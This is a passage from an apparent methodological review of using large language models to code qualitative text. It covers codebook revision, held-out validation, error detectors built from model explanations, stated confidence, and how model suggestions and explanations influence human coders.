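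Difficult definitions are still a problem. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to code what tutors said in mathematics lessons. With an early codebook of 29 tutoring moves, the models' combined codes matched the experts' on only 53.4% of 4,032 utterances.

### Renaming a code

Dunivin went further than Chew and colleagues by revising definitions and measuring the effect. One code, titled "Academic Repute", was for passages in which an academic engages with Du Bois's legacy. Human coders understood the title, but GPT-4 kept taking it to mean Du Bois's own standing as an academic. Numerous rewordings failed, but changing the title to "Out of the Mouth of Academics" helped, even with the original definition.

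Dunivin also renamed "Social/Political Activism" as "Social/Political Advocacy", because GPT-4 would not count social criticism as activism even when the prompt told it to. For the code Activist, adding that Du Bois's activism could be "either explicitly noted or clearly implied through context" raised kappa from 0.73 to 0.81. The table shows the combined effect of all the changes to titles and definitions on 111 passages:

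| Code | Passages with the code, human | Passages with the code, GPT-4 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 27 | 44 → 32 | 0.46 → 0.61 |
| Activist | 23 | 10 → 24 | 0.48 → 0.81 |
| Mention of Scholarly Work | 24 | 21 → 25 | 0.58 → 0.71 |
| Social/Political Advocacy | 51 | 39 → 49 | 0.56 → 0.64 |
| Out of the Mouth of Academics | 30 | 45 → 28 | 0.59 → 0.63 |
| Out of the Mouth of Activists | 11 | 21 → 6 | 0.21 → 0.30 |

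In the 2024 version of the study, Dunivin wrote that the new title for the academics code "dramatically improved performance". In the 2025 version, Dunivin wrote more cautiously that none of the wording changes dramatically improved kappa, but that they greatly reduced systematic error. The figures support the later account. They imply that GPT-4 at first wrongly applied the academics code to 18 passages and missed it in 3, and that after the revisions it wrongly applied the code to 7 and missed it in 9. Total errors fell only from 21 to 16, but they were no longer nearly all false positives. GPT-4's count for the activists code went from nearly twice the human count to about half of it, which suggests that the revision of that code overcorrected.

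Some revisions corrected the coding of the passages that had prompted them but introduced errors in passages that GPT-4 had coded correctly. A team that recodes only the disputed passages will miss these new errors and overestimate the improvement.

### Why an unfaithful explanation can still help

An explanation can help repair the codebook if it suggests a revision that the team can test by recoding, even if it doesn't report what produced the code. Suppose the model codes the man with the calendar as Adaptive and explains that the codebook lists calendars. The team adds that a calendar counts only if the patient keeps it himself. If the model then codes this passage and similar ones as Non-adaptive, and the other codes stay right, the codebook has improved even if the explanation was made up. If the interviewer's word "adapted" was the real cause, the code will probably stay Adaptive,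 and the team will have spent an hour on a revision that didn't fix the problem.

A successful revision doesn't show that the explanation was faithful, because any rewording can change the codes the model assigns, as Liu found. To check whether the new clause made the difference, a team can also test a reworded definition without it.

The team also can't use explanations to determine which reading of a definition it wants. He and colleagues tested this by giving a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the six models' disagreements and explanations and asking it to revise the tutoring codebook without expert guidance. The revision didn't improve accuracy on the 4,032 held-out utterances, which was 53.4% before and 53.1% after. When experts reviewed and edited 12 of the revised definitions, accuracy was still only 53.7%.

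The best result came from using the experts' own explanations. Two experts coded 120 utterances on which the models had disagreed, without seeing the models' codes, and explained each decision. This took each expert less than three hours. GPT-5.6 Sol then used the explanations to revise the codebook, and accuracy rose to 64.9%. The codebook that the experts had developed by hand over six months scored 57.8%, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because they brought those six months of experience to the shorter task. The models' disagreements helped identify which passages to discuss, but people had to decide what the codes meant.

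### Explanations that point to the wrong clause

A plausible but false explanation can lead the team to revise a part of the codebook that had no effect on the model's decision. According to Tai and Li, earlier research found that models may rely on code names or familiar associations instead of the definitions they receive. Dunivin's academics code is probably an example, since rewording the definition didn't help but changing the code's title did. An explanation that quoted the definition would have looked reasonable and encouraged another rewording.

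When this problem occurs, the disputed codes stay the same after the revision, though the model may now quote the new clause in its explanations to support them. To test whether the code's name is responsible, the team can replace every code's name with a neutral label, such as L001, keep the definitions and recode. If many of the assigned codes change, the names are affecting the coding. When Tai and Li did this with a codebook for political violence in Pakistan, the model did worse on the category Other without its name, so they kept the name and revised the definition.

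They also asked the model to name the strongest competing code and the part of the codebook that ruled it out. The answer gives the team a specific clause to test, though they treat these explanations only as supplementary evidence.

### Revisions that fit only the sample

Repeated revision can fit the codebook too closely to the passages used to develop it. *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives* (Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to find interview segments about meaningful relationships formed through the arts. After three rounds of revision, the model and both researchers agreed on all ten development segments, but on 100 new segments the model's F1 averaged about 0.83. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's assignments that match the human codes, with recall, the share of the human assignments that the model found. Many of the new disagreements concerned teachers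 and professional contacts, because the team still hadn't settled what made a relationship meaningful.

Tai and Li show the problem on a larger scale. Their model, Llama 3.3 70B, often coded unexplained killings as assassinations, because the codebook said that the code applied when a body showed bullet wounds or signs of torture. They added the condition that the victim had been deliberately singled out, and gave Other a positive definition in place of "does not fit into the other categories". They then compared F1 on the 573 development reports with F1 on 1,045 held-out ones:

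| Code | Development reports | Held-out reports |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 0.404 → 0.569 | 0.429 → 0.535 |
| Riot (not revised) | 0.667 → 0.764 | 0.725 → 0.771 |
| Assassination | 0.621 → 0.686 | 0.746 → 0.779 |
| Average of all 12 codes | 0.720 → 0.753 | 0.731 → 0.734 |

The repair of the code Other kept about two-thirds of its gain on the held-out reports, but the average gain shrank from 0.032 to 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. This was partly because some codes got worse. For government attacks on civilians, for example, recall on these reports fell from 0.33 to 0.26. Without the held-out reports, the team would have announced a better codebook overall, when it had mainly improved two or three codes.

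Dunivin scored the revised definitions on the same 111 passages used to revise them, so some of those gains may also not carry over to new passages. Dunivin acknowledges the risk and suggests keeping a separate test set. *Automated Annotation with Generative AI Requires Validation* (2023) reports modest improvements in most of 27 tasks after one round of codebook changes, but it also measured them on the passages that had prompted the changes. Even on those passages, recall fell more often than it rose.

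The held-out set must contain enough examples of the error. Tai and Li calculate that a revision must correct about eight passages for the improvement to be distinguishable from chance, assuming it makes no new errors. If the revision corrects d passages, the standard error of that count is roughly √d. The usual standard for a reliable test requires d/√d, or √d, to be at least 2.8, so d must be about 8. If an error affects 8% of the passages with a given code, the team needs about 8/0.08 = 100 passages with that code. For a rare code, finding that many can require thousands of passages in all, unless the team deliberately selects more examples of it.

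A revision that works for one model may harm another. On the codebook for summit statements, a change designed for Google's Gemma 4 31B raised Gemma's F1 on the targeted code by 0.044 but lowered Llama's average F1 by 0.035. A team that switches models therefore has to repeat the test.

### Codes that drift towards the model

If the team keeps accepting the model's reading, agreement can rise because the humans have changed their minds. In Jiang and colleagues' study, the model flagged a passage both researchers had missed, about an interviewee who had become friends with the school's janitor through poetry. The researchers disagreed about whether it counted, and the model's explanation persuaded them to widen the definition beyond friendships between peers in youth arts programmes. The change may well have been an improvement, but the code now covered more than it had at the start, and a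 comparison with earlier results would have to allow for that.

Oksanen, Lucero and Hämäläinen (2025), in *LLMCode*, found that designers using their coding tool were as willing to adapt their own coding to the model's output as to correct the model. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* describes such exchanges more favourably, as a way for researchers to renegotiate what their rules mean. The exchanges can serve that purpose if the team changes a concept to suit its research question. The risk is that the team settles on whatever definition is easiest for the model to apply. For example, coding every passage that mentions a calendar, alarm or notebook as Adaptive would probably produce excellent agreement, but the study would then be counting memory aids instead of adjustment.

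Held-out passages don't reveal drift if the people who code them have already adopted the new reading. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reduced this risk by fixing the codebook, drawing 200 new survey responses, and having two people code them without seeing the model's codes. Even so, on the 100 randomly chosen responses, the model agreed more closely with the person who had adapted the codebook into its prompt (kappa 0.71) than with the other coder (0.66). The difference is well within the margin of error, but it is a reason to include a coder who had no part in the revision.

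Tai and Li caution that a higher F1 doesn't show that a revision is substantively right, and suggest having people independently apply the original and revised codebooks. If people who haven't read the model's explanations apply Adaptive to 30% of the passages under the old definition and 45% of the same passages under the new one, the revision has changed what the code measures. The team should then read the passages whose coding changed and decide whether they show what the team set out to study.

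## Using explanations to find wrong codes

A team that has coded 20,000 passages with a finished codebook can usually have people check a few hundred of them. Explanations may help the team choose which ones, even if they don't show what produced the codes. After assigning a code, the model has to write something that connects it to the passage. If a patient sets his own alarms, the model can simply write, "The patient sets an alarm for his tablets." If his wife does everything and the model has still assigned Adaptive, the passage contains less evidence for the code, and the model may write that the patient "could be seen as adjusting with his wife's support". A program trained to recognise such wording can flag the code for a person to check.

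The wording of the explanations may vary simply with how well the code fits the passage, so even if a program can find errors from the wording, that doesn't show that the explanations are faithful.

### A detector for classroom talk

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 63 transcripts of mathematics lessons. GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro coded what the teachers said, using six codes for teaching moves, such as Restating (repeating a student's words exactly) and Revoicing (repeating the idea in different words). The prompt required a concise explanation whenever a move was present, which produced 30,300 codes with explanations. The reference codes came from trained educators, who had reached a kappa above 0.90.

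The researchers then trained five standard classifiers to predict, from the explanation alone, whether a code matched the reference code. They represented each explanation as a list of words, weighted by how often each word occurred in it and how rare the word was in the other explanations. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees. After training on 24,190 codes, it classified 81.1% of the other 6,110 correctly, with an F1 of 0.83.

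This detector can only flag codes that a model should not have assigned. It can't find moves that a model missed, because the models explained only the moves they found.

### What the F1 score measures

The paper gives two interpretations of its main result, a recall of 0.854. The abstract presents it as evidence that the detector found most of the incorrect codes. The results section says this recall reduces the risk of discarding valid codes, which makes sense only if it is the share of correct codes that the detector accepted. The second interpretation is probably right, since the detector predicts a variable called "IsCorrect".

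Ahtisham and colleagues don't state how many codes were wrong, but their figures imply it. Let q be the share of codes in the class that the F1 score describes. The detector misses 0.146q of all codes and, with a precision of 0.807, wrongly adds 0.854q × (1/0.807 − 1) = 0.204q. Together these errors make up 18.9% of the codes, so q = 0.189/0.350 = 0.54. The figures for the other four classifiers also give 54%. On the likelier reading, therefore, about 46% of the codes were wrong, and the results on the test set were roughly these:

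| | Detector accepts | Detector flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct codes | 2,820 | 480 | 3,300 |
| Wrong codes | 670 | 2,140 | 2,810 |
| Total | 3,490 | 2,620 | 6,110 |

The detector found about 76% of the wrong codes, and about 82% of the codes it flagged were wrong, giving an F1 for wrong codes of about 0.79. If a team accepted all the other codes unread, about 19% of them would be wrong, compared with 46% of all the codes. That is a large improvement, but still leaves too many errors for most studies. The F1 for correct codes was 0.83, which is less impressive given that accepting every code would score 0.70.

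Because so many codes were wrong, the detector's flags were bound to be right fairly often. Suppose only 10% of a project's codes are wrong, and the detector finds 76% of those but also flags 15% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 codes, it would flag 76 wrong ones and 135 correct ones, so only 36% of its flags would be right. Checking the flagged codes would still help the team, since 211 codes picked at random would contain only about 21 errors.

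### Utterances in both training and test sets

The 30,300 codes cover 10,522 utterances, about three codes each, mostly from different models. Ahtisham and colleagues split the codes randomly into training and test sets, balancing only the proportion of correct codes. GPT-5's code for an utterance could therefore be in the training set and o3's code for the same utterance in the test set. With 80% of codes in the training set, if one of an utterance's three codes is in the test set, there is a 1 − 0.2² = 96% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set.

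This matters because explanations repeat what the teacher said. If several models wrongly code a remark about a floating object, the detector can learn from one explanation that "floating" goes with wrong codes, and then recognise the other models' errors on the same remark. That won't help with a new lesson, so the published F1 is probably too high for new lessons, though we can't tell by how much. A fairer test would keep all the codes from a lesson together, in either the training set or the test set.

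The detector may also have used another shortcut. Words such as "repeats" reveal which code the model assigned, and some codes are wrong much more often than others, so a detector could do well just by flagging the unreliable codes. The researchers compared only classifiers that used the explanations as input. To find out what the wording adds, they would also have to compare the detector with a rule based only on each code's error rate.

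A detector trained on a single code can't use differences between codes, and some of these detectors did much worse. F1 was 0.86 for Pressing for Accuracy and 0.78 for Restating, but 0.48 for Pressing for Reasoning and 0.46 for Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas. The general detector scored 0.15 on that last code. The two codes with low scores, which are the ones a team most needs help with, require a judgement about what the teacher was trying to do.

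F1 also differed by model, at above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 but 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's explanations of wrong codes read more like its explanations of correct ones. But F1 for correct codes also rises with the share of codes that are correct. Accepting every code as correct would give an F1 of 0.70 for a model that is right 54% of the time and 0.82 for one that is right 70% of the time. Some of the differences between models, and between codes, may therefore come from differences in coding accuracy.

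### Words that went with wrong codes

Explanations of wrong codes were about five times as likely as explanations of correct codes to rely on hedging words such as "might" and "could", and twice as likely to use words such as "think" and "realize". They were also longer for most codes, but not for Getting Students to Relate, where a good explanation has to describe what the teacher and two students are doing. Contrasting words such as "but" and "however" were about equally common in both.

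Causal words such as "because" were more common in explanations of correct codes (0.18 per 100 words) than in explanations of wrong ones (0.12). At about 20 words per explanation, that is one causal word in every 28 explanations of correct codes and one in every 42 of wrong ones, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from seeing one.

Ahtisham and colleagues interpret the hedges as the model's uncertainty, but their own example doesn't fit this well. In an explanation of a wrong code, Gemini wrote that the teacher was clarifying "that the measurement might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". The "might" concerns the volume and expresses no doubt about the code. The sentence also contains "because", which is supposed to be a sign of a correct code. Similarly, "thinking" often refers to the students' thinking, as when a model justifies Pressing for Reasoning by saying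 that the teacher asked students to write about their thinking.

The words linked to particular codes are more informative. For Restating, "verbatim" was associated with correct codes and "clarify" and "rephrase" with wrong ones. In one explanation of a wrong code, the model wrote that the teacher repeated part of a remark "for clarification, changing the words". The codebook's definition of Restating rules out changing the words, so the explanation contradicts the code it is meant to support. A team can search for such contradictions without training a detector, and can also use them to revise the codebook.

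Two studies outside text coding suggest that hedging is generally a weak sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models factual questions. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, so about three-quarters of the errors had no hedge. Hedging had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that a signal ranks a random correct answer and a random wrong one in the right order.

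Hedging may also mostly reflect length. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), the number of hedges in Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after correcting for length. Those answers contain long calculations, so the result may not carry over to explanations of 20 words. Still, anyone building a detector should check whether it does better than a word count.

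Some wrong codes have explanations that show no sign of an error. In the earlier example, this was true of the 90 women's passages that the model wrongly coded as Non-adaptive. A detector that uses only the explanations would probably accept many of these codes, and the false difference between men and women would remain.

### Comparing the explanation with the passage

A program can also check which words in the passage an explanation mentions. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, had DeepSeek-R1 classify 70,000 short descriptions by the kind of thing described, 7,458 news items by topic and 25,000 film reviews by sentiment, with an explanation each time. Patil then trained simple classifiers that give each word a weight for or against a category. For each text, Patil took up to five of the most influential words on each side and measured what share of them the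 explanation mentioned:

| Texts | Supporting words mentioned, correct / wrong predictions | Contradicting words mentioned, correct / wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 51.5% / 30.2% | 12.0% / 21.1% |
| News items | 53.4% / 47.2% | 15.4% / 24.7% |
| Film reviews | 27.7% / 21.2% | 13.0% / 19.8% |

Explanations of wrong predictions mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones than explanations of correct predictions. These words also seem to have affected DeepSeek-R1's predictions. Its accuracy on the news items was 87.7% when Patil removed the contradicting words and 85.4% when Patil removed random ones. But the differences between explanations of wrong and correct predictions are too small for judging a single explanation. Even if a news item contained five contradicting words, an explanation of a wrong prediction would mention only about 0.5 more of them on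 average than an explanation of a correct one.

It is also unclear whose prediction the contradicting words contradict. Patil mostly defines them relative to DeepSeek-R1's prediction, but the description of the calculation uses the simple classifier's prediction. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 puts an article about a football club's share sale under Sports because of the words "club" and "season", while the classifier correctly chooses Business. Under the second definition, both words count as contradicting, even though they are good reasons for choosing Sports. Part of the pattern would then show only that the two systems had chosen different categories, which a team could discover by comparing their codes, without reading any explanations.

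### Two model coders that debate

Another way to look for errors is to have two models code the same passages and see where they differ. Kim and Mitchell used two copies of GPT-4o mini, a small, now old model, on tutoring dialogues, human-rights cases, answers to open-ended questions about music, and medical abstracts. Each dataset had five codes. For each code, both copies answered "present", "absent" or "undecidable" and justified the answer. When they disagreed, they debated for up to three rounds, and if they then agreed, they wrote a rule for similar cases. Both then recoded everything with the debates and new rules in the prompt.

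Kappa between the two coders was above 0.85 for every code, but F1 against the reference codes averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. The coders could therefore agree almost perfectly, each with a justification, and both be wrong. This is unsurprising, because two copies of one model are likely to share any misreading of the codebook. The average F1 may also be worse than it looks, because Kim and Mitchell balanced their data before calculating it. On a yes-or-no code that applies to half the passages, a coder that always answered yes would score 0.67.

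Disagreement and doubt were more informative than agreement. Accuracy averaged 0.60 on passages where the two copies conflicted or at least one answered "undecidable". Kim and Mitchell take this as a sign that such passages are less reliable, though they report F1 for the full results, so the size of the difference isn't clear. They also looked at what the debates signalled:

| Observation | Associated result |
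|---|---|
| More "undecidable" answers before the debates | Larger improvement in accuracy |
| More "undecidable" answers after recoding | Smaller improvement |
| More conflicts before the debates | No clear relationship |
| More conflicts after recoding | Smaller improvement |
| Longer debates | Higher accuracy after recoding |
| More conflicts resolved in debate | Lower accuracy after recoding |

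The last result held even for conflicts that the debate had resolved correctly. Kim and Mitchell suggest that long, unresolved debates bring out the details that define a code's limits, which then help with recoding. That is plausible, but these are correlations, and codes that provoke long debates may differ in other ways. The correlations also describe whole sets of passages, so a team can't use them to find which passage is miscoded. At most, they are a reason not to treat a passage as settled just because two models agreed after debating it.

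### Stated confidence and repeated runs

Asking the model how confident it is takes one extra line in the prompt. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, did this with 19 language models on tasks such as coding stance, politeness and persuasion. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. These are median results over 15 tasks:

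| Model | Calibration error | Items with confidence of at least 90% | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

A team using Fable 5.1 could accept about a fifth of its codes with few errors. With Luna, more than a third of the confident codes would be wrong. Results also varied between tasks. A specialised model that returns a probability for each code was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items in an empathy task, but 62% of those codes were wrong. Ibrahim and Zaki therefore recommend checking stated confidence against a small set of human codes for each concept.

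Repeated runs cost more, and they mainly show whether the model is consistent. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models code 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times with each of 12 prompt designs. Median kappa between runs was 0.91 (using a version for several coders), but median kappa with the majority of human coders was only 0.54. A model's stated confidence was also a better predictor of whether it would repeat its code than of whether people would agree with it. Zhao and Liu (2025), in *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, similarly found that the average confidence of eight models closely followed how much they agreed with each other.

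Asking for confidence can change the codes too. In Reiter and colleagues' experiment, it raised the share of tweets coded as offensive by 2.3 percentage points. A team that plans to ask for confidence should therefore include the question in the prompt it validates.

Ahtisham and colleagues didn't compare their detector with stated confidence or repeated runs. The closest comparison is Althoubi's, which used eight open-weight models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Agreement across eight runs was the best single signal. A combination of six signals, including agreement, hedging and length, did no better than agreement alone on question sets other than the one used to build it. This is a reason for coding teams to try the simple signals first, though text coding might give a different result.

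A model's runs can agree on a wrong code. Althoubi found that when a model reasons before answering, its wrong answers are more likely to match. On one set of four-option science questions, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B were the same 65% of the time without reasoning and 77% with it. A yes-or-no code has only one wrong answer, so wrong answers always match, and a model that consistently misreads the definition will show no disagreement. Current models also change few of their codes between runs. *Agreement Is Not Quality* reports kappas between 0.87 and 0.995 for four models that were each run twice on educators' messages.

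Once the detector exists, the method is cheaper than repeated runs, as Ahtisham and colleagues say. But they trained the detector on 24,190 codes whose correctness they already knew, and few teams have that many. A few hundred may be enough, but they didn't test this. Other methods don't depend on the wording of explanations. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a program that predicts errors from the model's code and stated confidence. For tutoring transcripts, *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) reports robust gains from having a model check its own codes and more selective gains from having another model check them.

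### When the model changes

A detector trained on explanations learns how particular models write in response to a particular prompt. A new model may hedge less, write longer explanations or use "clarify" where the old one used "repeat", and these changes may have nothing to do with whether its codes are right. Ahtisham and colleagues, who used four models that already have successors, call this a "moving-target problem" and expect detection to get harder as explanations of wrong codes become more fluent.

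Althoubi found that detectors built for one family of models usually still ranked another family's answers fairly well, but their estimates of how likely an answer was to be right could be far off. For the Olmo models, calibration error was 0.097 with a detector built for them and 0.343 with one built for Google's Gemma models. A team that accepts every code with an estimated 90% chance of being correct could no longer rely on that threshold after switching models. Length carried over worst of all the signals when the questions changed, so a new set of interviews alone may also make a detector less reliable.

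A better model can also make the flags less useful, because with fewer wrong codes to find, a larger share of flags are false alarms. Reviewers who are used to finding errors in four out of five flagged codes may then start changing correct codes, especially if they assume that a flag means the code is wrong.

The team should therefore retest the detector whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the codebook, and periodically even if it has changed nothing, because a provider can alter a model without changing its name. In each test, the model codes and explains passages that already have reference codes, and the team counts the errors among both the accepted and the flagged codes. The team should count errors separately for each code and for each group of speakers it plans to compare. If the detector catches most of the errors in men's passages but few of those in women's, correcting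 the flagged codes could make the comparison worse.

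## Showing explanations to human coders

A person who checks a flagged code usually sees the passage, the model's code and its explanation on one screen. For the man with the calendar, that might be the transcript, the code "Adaptive", and a sentence about how he looks at the calendar every morning. A reviewer may agree with "Adaptive" because the suggested code tipped a close decision, because the explanation pointed to something in the passage, or because the explanation sounded convincing. The reviewer may also become more confident without becoming more accurate. To tell these effects apart, an experiment has to measure confidence separately and compare people who see only the passage, people who also see the code, and people who see the explanation as well. Experiments on text coding usually leave out at least one of these groups.

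### Suggested codes without explanations

People adopt many suggested codes even when no explanation comes with them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers code excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five people coded each of 200 excerpts from New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using a codebook of 20 codes. Some groups worked unaided and others saw the codes GPT-4 had assigned. An excerpt received a code if at least three of the five coders chose it.

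Among coders who worked without suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the codes that GPT-4 had assigned. When coders saw those codes as suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on the display. GPT-4's F1 against the majority codes rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its own codes were the same in both comparisons. The ranking of personal motives for vaccination decisions also changed. Coders without suggestions found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, making it the rarest motive, while coders with suggestions found it in 19, making it the joint second most common.

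Coders who saw GPT-4's suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for unaided coders, partly because they also had to rate the suggestions. They reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but did no better on the comprehension questions hidden among the excerpts.

Some of the extra agreement may reflect better coding. With 20 codes to consider, people overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. Schroeder and colleagues didn't ask experts which set of codes was better, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from useful reminders and how much from anchoring. Either way, the assisted codes don't show what people would have chosen by themselves.

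Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign 20 topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert coded one transcript unaided and another while seeing the topics GPT-4 had assigned, again without explanations. Mean kappa between the experts and GPT-4 rose from 0.44 to 0.72, and the experts' average speed more than doubled.

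| Expert | Kappa with GPT-4, unaided → with suggestions | Words per minute, unaided → with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 110 → 130 |
| 2 | 0.37 → 0.71 | 92 → 215 |
| 3 | 0.60 → 0.62 | 87 → 330 |
| 4 | 0.29 → 0.84 | Excluded because of interruptions |

The individual figures don't support Choi and colleagues' claim that speed tended to rise with agreement. Expert 3 worked almost four times as fast as before but agreed with GPT-4 hardly any more, while Expert 1 agreed much more at nearly the same speed. A team therefore can't assume that a reviewer who takes their time is judging independently. The study had only four people and used different transcripts, so some of these differences may come from the texts.

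Suggestions also affected which topics the experts thought of. Before this task, two of them had drawn up a topic list with access to GPT-4's list, and the other two without it. The pair with access ended with 12 topics and the other pair with 27. All four then agreed on a final list of 20, five of which had no counterpart in GPT-4's list. One of the five was policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended.

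### Explanations in text coding

Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Loop*, used a model's explanations to improve human coding, without showing coders the model's own decisions. Eleven volunteers read the captions of 200 Instagram posts and decided whether each post was sponsored. GPT-3.5 supplied key words and a short reason, for example that a post included a discount code. Seven volunteers coded without this help and eight coded with it; four of them did both.

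Everyone in the group agreed on about 46.5% of the posts without explanations and 54.5% with them. Seven of the eight people who saw explanations said they felt more confident. The majority's codes also matched GPT-3.5's hidden answers more often, on 90.5% of posts with explanations and 85.5% without. Among the four people who coded both ways, the match rose from 78.5% to 87.0%. Readers can evidently infer the model's answer from its explanation, since a sentence about a discount code, for example, shows which answer the model favours.

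Bertaglia and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved accuracy, but they measured accuracy only on posts openly declared as advertisements. The rise from 90.6% to 93.8% corresponds to one more post coded correctly out of 32. They had no reference codes for judging whether the new codes were better for undeclared advertising, the hard part of the task.

The researchers had also instructed GPT-3.5 to lean towards "sponsored" when it was unsure. People who read its explanations labelled 59.8% of the posts as sponsored, compared with 54.6% for those who did not, so the instruction may have influenced the human coders through the explanations. The evidence is weak, because among the four people who coded both with and without explanations, the share rose by only 1.4 percentage points.

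In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) studied people who develop a prompt without reference codes. Twenty participants wrote instructions for GPT-4o to rate tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They looked at the results, revised the instructions at least four times, and then rated 50 tweets by hand. Eight participants saw GPT-4o's explanations while revising, and 12 did not.

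Participants who saw explanations agreed more with each other in their hand ratings, with a mean kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.19 in the other group. Their prompts were less likely to improve. GPT-4o matched the participant's own ratings better with the final prompt than with the first for 2 of the 8 participants who saw explanations and 7 of the 12 who did not. Those who saw explanations also made smaller changes to their rules.

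He and colleagues infer that the explanations encouraged people to adopt the model's way of rating, though they didn't measure this directly. One of their results supports the inference more than they recognise. The first prompts scored 59% in the group with explanations and 51% in the other group, which they treat as an advantage that existed before anyone had seen an explanation. But the score compares GPT-4o's output with ratings that participants made at the end of the session. If the explanations had led people to rate more like GPT-4o, their final ratings would match even its earliest output better, leaving less room for improvement. Chance could also produce this pattern in groups of 8 and 12, especially as two people who had declined the explanations were counted in the other group.

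### What the answer adds and what the explanation adds

A study of visual puzzles separates the three effects most clearly. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people patterns with a missing panel. Participants answered each puzzle and rated their confidence. They could revise both after seeing an AI system's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map from another system showing which areas of the image had influenced its answer.

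| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate but no more confident when they saw the answer, and the explanation then increased only their confidence. Part of that increase may have come from looking at the puzzle a third time, since nobody did so without an explanation. But the overall result fits Hong and Roth's experiment with human predictors, in which explanations also raised confidence far more than accuracy.

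An experiment that compares unaided people with people who see both the model's code and its explanation would make the explanation seem responsible for the whole gain in accuracy, even though in this case the code alone produced it. The result also gives a coding team reason to distrust its reviewers' confidence, because feeling surer after seeing explanations is weak evidence that their codes are right.

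### When readers can check the explanation

Cohen and colleagues also report the strongest evidence in favour of explanations. They gave 80 people ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right. Each group of 20 people saw different additional information with the answers.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
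|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, so persuasion alone can't account for the gain. The people who saw explanations were also the only group to beat ChatGPT-5's accuracy of 60%. The paper gives the same test statistic for corrected errors and for overall accuracy, so one is probably a copying mistake, but the difference in accuracy is large. Even with the explanations, people left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

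A parallel experiment with 100 people and the visual puzzles gave no such result. All four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and the differences among them were not significant. People corrected 16.2% of the wrong answers when they saw Claude's explanations and 37.5% when they saw probabilities, but this gap isn't strong evidence against explanations. The revised paper, which has a new title and conclusion, reports no significant difference across the conditions (p = 0.055). The two groups also saw answers from different AI systems, so the information on the screen wasn't the only difference between them.

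The contrast between the tasks may arise because readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question. If a step doesn't follow, readers can see the sentence it misuses on the same screen. A description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the pattern itself. But the explanations also came from different models, so ChatGPT-5's may have been better.

Text coding resembles the LSAT questions because the passage and the definition are both in words. But a sound argument can establish the one right answer to an LSAT question, while an argument for coding a text as Adaptive can be accurate at every step and still not settle the choice. Checking explanations may not save effort either. He and colleagues expected that, for most short texts, reading the text and judging an explanation would take more work than reading the text carefully and deciding without one.

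### How often the model is right

Explanations can raise accuracy even if they don't help readers tell right codes from wrong ones. Let p be the share of right codes among those a reader sees. If the reader accepts a share a of the right codes and a share b of the wrong ones, accuracy on a yes-or-no code is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

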